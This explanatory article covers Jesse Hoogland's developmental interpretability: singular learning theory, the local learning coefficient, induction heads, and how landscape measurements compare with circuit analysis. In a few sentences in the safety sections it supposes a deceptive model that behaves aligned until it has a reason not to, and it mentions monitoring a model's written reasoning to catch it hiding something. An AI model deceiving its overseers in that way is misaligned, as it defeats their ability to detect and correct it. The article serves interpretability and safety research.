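# Jesse Hoogland on developmental interpretability and circuit-level mechanistic interpretability

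## Circuits, loss landscapes and the learning coefficient

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. Most of this work starts from a network that has finished training. Since 2023, Jesse Hoogland, co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, has argued for studying how a network's internal structure forms during training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by analogy with developmental biology, which explains an organism through its growth from an embryo. The approach takes its mathematics from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

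Researchers disagree about how much this adds to ordinary work on circuits. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a circuit is and what SLT measures. A small mechanism called the induction head is a good first example, because researchers know fairly well how it works and that it appears abruptly during training.

### What a circuit is and how researchers test one

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Current models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, so any component can affect any later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines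 a circuit as a sparse subgraph of these connected components that is causally responsible for a behaviour. More loosely, a circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

A component can be active during a task without affecting the answer, so researchers test whether it plays a causal role. The basic test is ablation, which removes a component's output and measures how much worse the predictions get. Activation patching is a finer test. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted input with a different correct answer, then reruns the clean input with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the answer changes, the component contributed to it. To test a whole circuit, researchers check that removing it damages the behaviour (necessity) and that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour (sufficiency).

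Removing a component's output means replacing it with something else, and choosing the replacement is awkward. A zero may push the network into a state it never normally enters. An average over many inputs usually disturbs the network less, but it can also fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of a component whose activations lie on a circle, so that their mean lies at the centre rather than on the circle. A third option is to substitute the activation from a different input of the same kind. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit work, the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

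Ablations also need a control, because deleting almost anything does some harm. The experiments in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had a good one. Zeroing all the induction heads left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters guessing at chance on a synthetic sequence task, while zeroing an equal number of other heads, picked at random, did little. (A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance without its induction heads, though much reduced.)

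Even a circuit that passes such a test may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and found that ablating the heads and MLP blocks in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method of finding circuits. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

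### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The first head stores at each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it. The second head, called the induction head, matches the current "Mrs" against those records, attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens repeated twice.

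The same work tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text to predict later text) as the difference in loss, the model's prediction error, between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Some predictions got worse. For example, after seeing "Mrs Dursley" twice, a model past the bump was less likely to predict "Mrs Potter" than it had been before.

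Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could appear together because of a shared cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. A one-layer transformer cannot build the two-head circuit, and it shows no jump. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could build the circuit, the one-layer model showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and only about 15 training snapshots each, and they called the evidence for those models correlational.

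Later work has narrowed the claim. "In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, provided that heads scoring high as both types were left in place. Induction heads mattered more on the 50th-versus-500th-token measure, at least in models above 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three other models.

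Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed role later in training, which could not have been seen in the finished network. They saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the harder function-vector mechanism.

The timing of the jump is also regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that batch size (the number of sequences the model processes per update) and context length (the length of those sequences) predict when induction heads appear, while model size makes no significant difference. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training of a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter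 space, and observed that only three of them account for the head's emergence. Olsson and colleagues had already guessed that a change this large must correspond to a very large feature of the loss landscape. This landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all possible parameter settings, and SLT is a theory about its shape.

### Many settings, one function

Classical statistics mostly deals with models that Watanabe calls regular. A regular model has one best parameter setting, and the loss rises in every direction away from it, like the inside of a bowl. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls every other case singular and points out that models with layers or hidden variables fail the regularity condition, which means neural networks are singular.

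Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes. The best settings therefore form a valley floor along which the loss is constant. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that this symmetry is the boring kind, since every such network has it. The more interesting ways to change parameters without changing the loss differ between solutions, because different solutions leave different parameters unused.

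The local learning coefficient (LLC) puts a number on how constrained a solution is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take a minimum of the loss and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of that set, roughly as

volume ∝ ε^LLC

The full law also has a logarithmic factor, which often drops out. In a regular model with d parameters, the LLC is d/2, so each parameter determined by the data contributes one half. In a singular model, the LLC is usually lower than d/2.

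A two-parameter model is enough to show the difference. With the loss u² + v², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the coefficient is 1, the regular value for two parameters. The loss (u + v)², an example from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), doesn't change when u rises and v falls by the same amount. Its minimum is therefore a whole line, and the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, and its length doesn't depend on ε (the parameters have to stay within some bounded region, or the area would be infinite). The area is therefore proportional to ε^½, and the coefficient is ½. Dividing ε by 100 makes the disc's area 100 times smaller but the strip's area only 10 times smaller.

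The volume law also covers cases where counting directions and halving fails. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. At the origin, where they cross, one can move along either axis without raising the loss, but not along both at once. Lau and colleagues give the coefficient there as ¼. The LLC can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose excess loss is half as large. Nobody can work out the coefficient of a real network by hand, so researchers estimate it by sampling settings near the trained one.

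### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, and updates it as data arrive. The updated distribution is the posterior. To compare two regions of the landscape, each around its own solution, one compares how much posterior probability each region holds. The negative logarithm of a region's share, up to a constant common to all regions, is its free energy F, so lower free energy means more probability. For large n, the number of samples, Watanabe's central result gives

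F ≈ nL + LLC × log n

where L is the loss at the region's best point and the logarithm is natural.

A rough argument explains the second term. The posterior weights each setting by e^(−n × loss), so settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The region's total weight is then about e^(−nL) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, this volume scales as (1/n)^LLC. Taking the negative logarithm of the total weight gives the formula.

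The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalises complexity and grows far more slowly. Suppose solution A has loss 0.20 and LLC 10, while solution B has a slightly lower loss of 0.19 but is much more tightly constrained, with LLC 50.

| Samples (n) | F of solution A | F of solution B | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,092 | 2,361 | A |
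| 42,600 | 8,627 | 8,627 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 20,115 | 19,576 | B |

With 10,000 samples, nearly all the posterior probability is on the simpler solution, A, and with 100,000 nearly all of it is on the more accurate solution, B. The change is sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. A thousand samples before the two solutions are equally probable, A is more than 8,000 times as probable as B, and a thousand samples after that point, B is more probable by about the same factor. In SLT, this sudden move of the posterior from one kind of solution to another is called a phase transition. In a regular model, by contrast, the posterior gradually concentrates around a single point.

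At this level of approximation, the posterior's preference between two solutions with equal loss depends only on the LLC, and Wang and Murfet (2026) conclude in *Patterning* that it favours the one with the lower coefficient. Watanabe notes, however, that the region with the lowest free energy, which the posterior favours, need not generalise best to data outside the training sample.

The formula is also an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms. In the example above, adding a constant of 20 to one solution's free energy would move the crossing by about 2,200 samples. Researchers have to check case by case whether the predicted switch happens at realistic sample sizes.

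### Two senses of "phase transition"

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) made such a check in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network's weights can be drawn as arrows in a plane, and in good solutions the arrowheads form regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon constrains three more parameters, each adding one half to the LLC. The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and direct sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700.

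They then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The loss stayed on plateaus and dropped suddenly between them, and the plateaus matched solutions from the same family of polygons. Chen and colleagues call these drops dynamical transitions. They happen to a single network over training time, unlike Bayesian transitions, which happen to a probability distribution as the sample grows. SGD is not Bayesian updating, and either kind of transition can occur without the other. The switch from pentagon to hexagon was clear in the posterior but never appeared in their SGD runs.

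Much of the literature uses the term even more loosely, for any abrupt structural change in training. Aoyama and colleagues treat "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" as synonyms. The induction bump is a phase transition in this loose sense, but that doesn't establish whether it is also one in Watanabe's sense. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that the two kinds of transition appear different. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still genuine SLT transitions, reasoning that the geometry of the same loss landscape governs both.

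## Hoogland's case for studying training, and the case for studying circuits in finished models

Hoogland set out the case for studying training in July 2023, in a podcast interview and in the founding post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Hoogland was then a research assistant in David Krueger's lab in Cambridge. Timaeus did not exist yet; its founders announced it that October. The argument is plainest in the interview, which uses almost no mathematics.

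### The argument from tractability

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can, at least in principle, understand most of what goes on inside a neural network.
2. Doing this for a network at one moment in time is probably intractable.
3. A network acquires its concepts and skills piece by piece during training.
4. Isolating the moment when a piece forms shows researchers where in the network to look for it.
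5. Therefore, following structure as it forms may be much easier than analysing all of it at the end.

Hoogland presented it as an assumption that networks can be understood, and as a personal judgement that understanding them at a single moment is intractable. Hoogland sometimes made a stronger claim than that studying training is "easier", and at one point in the interview called watching structure form the only way to build an exhaustive picture of it.

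Two years later Hoogland explained the reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a joint interview with Murfet. Every interpretability method tries to replace billions of parameters with a smaller number of things to understand. If a network's history consists of far fewer changes than it has parameters, those changes are worth studying. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether each training step counts as a change. Hoogland said no, because there are too many steps for that to simplify anything. The unit has to be larger, and SLT provides one, the phase transition.

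Some of these transitions would not show in the loss. Hoogland and Murfet described two kinds, both of which lower the free energy. In the ordinary kind, the network gets more accurate and its LLC rises. In the other kind, the loss stays about the same while the LLC falls, because the network has found a simpler way to do what it already did. Their example is grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds a general rule that fits them equally well, so the training loss doesn't reveal the change. Murfet added that nobody expects a large model's loss curve to show hundreds of clear steps, so researchers need finer instruments to find any structure in a process that looks smooth.

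In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk from September 2025, Hoogland showed a map of a developing zebrafish embryo, in which cell lineages split repeatedly into more specialised types, and said that there are logarithmically fewer transitions than end states. That is true along a single lineage, where ten two-way splits lead to one of 1,024 cell types. But an embryo contains all of its cell types at once, and a tree of two-way splits with 1,024 ends has 1,023 splits. How much work it would save to study transitions instead of end states therefore depends on whether a neural network develops more like a single lineage or a whole embryo. If training takes the whole network through one sequence of transitions, a short list of them could identify which of many possible networks training produced. If hundreds of components specialise separately, the list of transitions may be about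 as long as the list of components.

### Two arguments from safety

Hoogland also gave two safety reasons for studying transitions. One is that dangerous capabilities or misaligned values may become hard to remove once they form, so developers need to know when a model first acquires them.

The other is that a system may be easiest to steer while it is changing. Hoogland compared this to a magnet. Above its Curie temperature, a magnet has no overall magnetisation. As it cools past that point, it acquires a north and a south pole, and a tiny push can determine which way they point. Once the magnet has settled, turning it around takes a much larger push. The interviewer asked whether tiny differences in a network's weights could likewise determine whether it becomes deceptive. Hoogland called that speculative and gave the more concrete example of the toy network that compresses its inputs into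 polygons, where small differences at a transition determine which of several possible arrangements results.

This kind of steering requires noticing the transition in time. In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers could detect a transition in advance. Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind the underlying change. In the few cases studied so far, the learning coefficient had changed earlier, but Murfet did not know whether it changed early enough for researchers to detect a structure as it starts to form. Advance warning may not be essential, because a developer who notices late can go back to a saved checkpoint and continue with different data, though this means repeating part of the training.

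John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that the post understated its case. He argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to see where its behaviour is heading. This extrapolation fails at transitions, which in his view makes them the most important moments for safety. His argument requires fewer assumptions than Hoogland's, because it works even if most of a network's structure forms gradually, as long as the dangerous surprises come from transitions. However, it supports using transitions as a warning, which wouldn't explain what the network has learned.

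### The founding post and its four ways to fail

In their post, Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden contrasted the basic units of the two approaches. Circuit work uses features (internal representations of particular concepts or properties) and circuits, while developmental interpretability uses SLT's phases and phase transitions and tries to understand the network one transition at a time. The four also credited mechanistic interpretability as their inspiration, and their two main examples, induction heads and the polygon network, come from it.

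They had a modest aim and an ambitious one. The modest aim was to detect when a structural change happens, trace it to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with what the network already contains. People who run safety tests or search for circuits would then know when and where to look. In the plan for the first six months, researchers would save checkpoints at the transitions, apply mechanistic interpretability to them, and compare the results with the structures in the final network. Under this modest aim, most of the explanation would still come from circuit analysis.

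The authors had the ambitious aim of reading a network's training history as an account of the program it runs. They were inspired by the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result from logic and computer science. In one simple model of computation, a program can be identified with a record of the steps that built it. The authors hoped that a network's sequence of transitions might serve as such a record, combined with any less universal knowledge the network has picked up from its data. They offered this as a guiding intuition, and the only preliminary work they cited concerned a different class of learning machines.

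Their list of ways the programme could fail is unusually direct:

- **Too infrequent.** A few large structures, such as induction heads, form in transitions, and the network acquires almost everything else gradually.
- **Too frequent.** Some part of the network is nearly always in transition, and researchers have no good way to pick out the changes that matter.
- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the model, so researchers have to reinterpret the whole network each time.
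- **Too isolated.** Important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can combine the separate findings into an account of the finished model.

If any of these is true, it doesn't follow from structure forming piece by piece that watching it form is easier. A network could learn piece by piece and still have too many pieces, or pieces too big or too disconnected, for its training history to help.

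The authors argued against only one of the four, "too large". They cited evidence that models can perform excellently even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional part of the parameter space, and that classifiers with k categories tend to learn in a slowly changing k-dimensional subspace. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every weight in the network, so a low-dimensional change need not be confined to a small set of weights. They also cited pruning, in which researchers delete many of a network's weights and keep most of its performance. Pruning bears more directly on whether a few weights account for most of a network's performance, but it doesn't show that each transition is local.

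They worried more about how common transitions are. Their working hypothesis was that not all of a network's knowledge emerges in transitions, but enough does for transitions to organise the study of the rest. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the October 2023 launch post, the founders said the strongest critique they knew was that transitions exist, but nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. They called developmental interpretability a good investment if many important structures form in transitions, and made finding out whether they do one of their top priorities. They warned that this would be difficult because simple measurements can miss transitions.

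### From development to geometry and data

Over the next few years Hoogland put less weight on transitions and more on the shape of the loss landscape around a given network. In a late 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Filan remarked that developmental interpretability and the use of SLT for alignment had seemed almost synonymous. Hoogland replied that development is only one part. Researchers can also take a single snapshot of a model and study how the geometry around it changes when they measure the loss on different data. A qualitative change might indicate that the model handles the new data by a different mechanism. This approach can be used on a finished model without its training history.

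*Timaeus in 2024*, the organisation's annual review from February 2025, divided its work into "reading" (interpretability) and "writing" (alignment). It called mechanistic interpretability more bottom-up and Timaeus's own approach more top-down, since Timaeus had started with one number for the whole model and moved towards measurements of particular components and kinds of data. A footnote added that it is possible to study development without SLT and to use SLT without studying development.

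The writing half rests on an argument about data. In a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argued that most alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data, and so shape a model's structure and generalisation only indirectly. Hoogland developed the point in a September 2025 talk, arguing that data determines which structures form, and those structures determine how the model behaves in deployment. Both steps are ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same training loss in different ways, and two networks that behave identically in training can diverge afterwards. The worst case is a deceptive model that acts like an aligned one until it has a reason not to. Hoogland sees interpretability as trying to trace a model's generalisation to the structures responsible for it, and alignment as choosing data that produces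 the right structures. The long-term hope is patterning, Timaeus's term for working backwards from the properties one wants in a model to the training data that would produce them.

In *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland compared the top-down approach to hitting the model with a hammer and seeing how it responds. Slightly disturbing the weights can link a component to a kind of data without revealing the exact steps from input to output. Hoogland counted this as an advantage, since it could help explain a behaviour before anyone has a full mechanistic account, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know precisely what a component computes.

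In October 2025 Hoogland gave a practical reason for having started with development. The LLC is a coarse measure that gives a single number for a network, but tracking it over training gives a whole curve, which contains much more information. With better tools, Hoogland wrote, Timaeus no longer always needed the extra developmental information. This is a considerable retreat from the 2023 claim that watching structure form is the only route to an exhaustive picture. If better measurements of a finished network are enough, the supposed intractability of studying a single moment looks more like a limit of the early tools.

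Hoogland still described Timaeus's theory of change as centred on development. The newer argument for studying development concerns steering. The same training example can help a model at one stage and harm it at another, so a developer has to choose the order of the data as well as its content, and a snapshot of the finished model does not record that order. However, Hsu's description of a 2026 interview with Hoogland, in *AI DOOM*, introduced Timaeus's work through the link between loss-landscape geometry and internal structure, and did not mention development.

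### Studying training without singular learning theory

The idea of studying how structure forms during training is older than Timaeus. The founding post credits Naomi Saphra, whose essay *Interpretability Creationism* proposes that researchers run whatever analysis they use on a finished model on several earlier checkpoints too. An explanation of the model's strategy may be wrong if it makes no sense given what happened early in training. Analyzing earlier checkpoints takes little extra effort, because several families of language models come with public ones. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that hardly anyone was interested in the training dynamics of language models when Saphra began studying them as a doctoral student.

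When a commenter raised Saphra's proposal, Hoogland replied that the main difference was the founding post's emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. In October 2025, Hoogland made a sharper distinction, proposing the name "interpretability-over-time" for any use of interpretability methods across training and reserving "developmental interpretability" for a three-step method. In this method, researchers model SGD as an idealised Bayesian learner, use SLT to derive predictions and measuring tools for that learner, and then apply both to networks trained by SGD. Hoogland acknowledged that many people use the two terms interchangeably.

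Evidence for studying training is not automatically evidence for SLT. For example, Yin and Steinhardt scored heads at different checkpoints and found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, without using the LLC or any Bayesian theory. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman and colleagues also argue for studying training without relying on SLT. If that programme succeeds, it would support Hoogland's original claim that researchers should study training, but leave open whether they need SLT to do so.

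### The case for finished models

Defenders of circuit work can argue that people use the finished model, and whether it will deceive them depends on its final weights. Two training histories that end in the same weights give the same model, so everything that determines its behaviour is present at the end. Hoogland can accept this, because the 2023 argument was about how hard that information is to extract. But relying on training history can also mislead a researcher. Someone who identified induction heads when they formed, and never looked again, would misdescribe those that later took on another role. An outside auditor who receives only the final weights also has no history to study.

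Murfet's reply concerns what happens when training continues. In *Embryology of AI*, he expressed enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into more interpretable features, but pointed out that no mathematical foundation connects them to generalisation. If researchers find a circuit in a model and the developer then trains the model further, the researchers cannot tell from the method alone whether their findings still hold. Murfet had put this to Chris Olah, a pioneer of circuit research at Anthropic, who answered that further training probably repurposes existing features and circuits. Murfet found Anthropic's comparisons of features before and after fine-tuning consistent with that, and thought it reasonable to keep checking case by case. He doubted, though, that such checks could provide the high level of assurance that safety might require, and SLT does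 not yet provide it either.

A second strength of circuit work is that researchers test their explanations directly, through ablation and patching. Measurements of the loss landscape can suggest that two heads work together, but researchers have to intervene on the model to confirm it. Hoogland told Filan that Timaeus still used ablations for this confirmation after its landscape measurements had pointed towards a new circuit.

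Researchers have also applied circuit methods to commercial models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from sparse features, and used it to graph how features influenced one another on a given prompt. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed an intermediate step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. In the September 2025 talk, Hoogland cited Anthropic's circuits as the canonical example of networks learning real algorithms, so part of the motivation for the landscape approach comes from this work.

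The method's limits give some support to the worry about tractability, since explaining particular answers is far from giving an exhaustive account of the model. Each graph covers one prompt, and the Anthropic team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended to one token and not another.

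Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work at Google DeepMind, was once among the best-known advocates of reverse-engineering networks completely, and the founding post quotes Nanda's conjecture that "phase changes are everywhere". Nanda gave up on complete reverse-engineering in 2025 and now favours partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems, alongside other safeguards such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said it was remarkable that reading this reasoning works at all, and called the method very fragile.

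Nanda thus accepts Hoogland's claim that a complete account of a finished network is probably out of reach. But studying training may not provide one either, since a complete account may be unattainable by any method. The original argument also matters less on this view, because a researcher who only wants to know whether a model is hiding something doesn't need a full list of its structures or of the transitions that produced them. Nanda's position fits fairly well with the founding post's modest aim of showing when and where to apply other tools, but not with the ambition to read a network's program from its history.

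Nanda, Hoogland and Murfet are among the many researchers who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey led by Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai. The survey's definition of mechanistic interpretability does not require the network to have finished training, so developmental interpretability can count as a branch of the field.

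## Whether landscape measurements find the circuits

Hoogland's case rests on two testable claims. The first is that important structure forms in detectable stages. The second is that the LLC picks out the same structure that circuit researchers find by intervening on a model. Timaeus and its collaborators have tested these claims mostly on small models. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, then made a more demanding comparison on a billion-parameter model. All of these experiments move a network's parameters away from their trained values and measure how the loss changes.

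### How researchers estimate the LLC

The standard estimator, from Lau and colleagues, starts at the trained setting and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. This procedure is called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at the trained setting)

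where n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the sampler can wander a long way without the loss rising, and the estimate is low.

A single parameter shows why this roughly counts constrained directions. Suppose that moving the parameter a distance u raises the loss by ½μu², where μ is the curvature, and that the pull back has strength γ. The sampled positions then have variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the estimate is

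½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A sharply curved direction contributes almost ½, the regular value for one parameter, and a flat direction contributes nothing. A direction with μ = γ/(nβ) contributes ¼. The estimate therefore depends on the researcher's choice of β and γ, especially if many directions have intermediate curvature.

Another difficulty is that SLT defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training anyway in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). In an accompanying post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, members of the team called this "a slight sleight of hand" but defended it by saying that the resulting curves agreed with many independent measurements.

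### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, made of two layers of attention heads without MLP blocks, and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression in context. Each input to the second model was a series of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, which the model had to infer to predict the next output. The team estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints and placed a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

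| Model | Stage | Training steps | LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | LM1 | 0–900 | rises | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | LM2 | 900–6,500 | rises | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | falls | Begins to form heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rises | Forms induction heads and learns in context |
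| Regression | LR1 | 0–1,000 | rises | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | rises | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| Regression | LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | falls | Many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| Regression | LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | falls | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a fifth stage in which the team found no significant change.

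The induction circuit is the best evidence here for Hoogland's first claim. Olsson and colleagues had already described it, and the stage boundaries came from the LLC curve alone, yet the circuit's two halves formed in adjacent stages. Training with other random seeds gave similar divisions. The evidence for the remaining stages is weaker, because the team searched for changes to match them, and with enough measures of behaviour, some change will appear in most periods of training. The team also left it to future work to show a causal link between the LLC and the changes.

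The circuit took shape across three stages, however. The heads that later formed it began to read from and write to shared directions of the residual stream during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. The earliest sign of the circuit came from a measure of how heads connect, which is a tool of circuit research.

The stages with a falling LLC are the most interesting for safety, because some of them barely show in the loss curve. During LR3 and LR4 the regression model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss would not have noticed the model becoming more fragile. The collapsed normalisation weights make the output insensitive to many other parameters, which the team thinks explains part of the fall in the LLC. This fall fits Hoogland and Murfet's second kind of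 transition, in which a network simplifies at roughly constant loss. But Hoogland and colleagues called a full theory of such stages an open problem, and they could not explain the fall during LM3.

### From the whole model to single heads

An LLC for the whole model can show that something changed, but not where. To address this, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let the sampler move the weights of only one attention head, which gives an LLC for that head. They also measured the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Their paper, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used the same two-layer language model design.

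The curves for different heads started out alike and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the types the team had assigned from the heads' behaviour. Induction heads ended with low values. Values were higher for heads that had memorised many "multigrams", which are common sequences of usually three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. This makes sense if the LLC measures complexity, since memorising many sequences is more complex than following the one short rule that induction requires.

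Two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. The team predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the model's worst-affected predictions did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also found a new circuit. To isolate simple multigrams, they measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple patterns. From about LM3, the multigram heads in the first layer became less sensitive to this text. That was surprising, because ablations showed these heads predicting multigrams throughout training. They guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to helping second-layer heads predict more complex ones, such as nested brackets.

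The team found support for the guess using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only on its way to one other component. They disrupted what the first-layer multigram heads sent to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. This began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they had predicted, while the effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training.

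This is the clearest success for the founding post's modest aim, since the landscape measurement suggested when and where to look and circuit methods confirmed what was there. The study also supports Hoogland's preference for studying training, because Wang and colleagues could not confidently group the heads without seeing how their values changed over time. They could not guarantee that the values were accurate, but they had reason to trust the estimates' ranking of the heads. It is less clear how much effort the method saves, because a two-layer model has few enough heads that a patient researcher could test every pair directly.

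### Susceptibilities

By 2026 Timaeus had moved to a related measurement, the susceptibility, which needs only one checkpoint. It measures how a component would respond if a particular example became slightly more common in the training data. Researchers estimate this without retraining the model. They sample settings near the trained one, as for the LLC, and at each setting they record both a quantity tied to the component and the example's loss minus the average loss. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between these two values, so it is large and positive when the component's quantity tends to rise as the example's loss falls relative to the average. Computing it for every attention head gives each example a list of numbers, one per head.

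In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this for 780,000 tokens in context, using a 14-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. The clusters reflected the tokens' function as well as their spelling. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from those used for formatting. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" were clustered together when they came after a subject.

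About half of the clusters (259) matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This suggests that the two methods detect some of the same patterns in text. The match is weaker evidence about circuits, because a cluster shows which inputs the model treats alike, not how it processes them step by step.

In the study's largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, clusters found in the smallest model were still much more coherent than random groups of tokens. But Gordon and colleagues found only 241 to 358 clusters when they searched the larger models directly. They suggested that sampling gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Murfet and other Timaeus researchers have also applied the LLC and related methods to models of 6.9 and 9 billion parameters, but they had no independently identified circuit to check the results against.

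### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues supplied such a circuit. They worked with Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints and 144 components (eight heads and one MLP block in each of 16 layers). The task was to complete nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". The known algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets and always closes the most recent one, so the researchers knew what information to look for inside the network.

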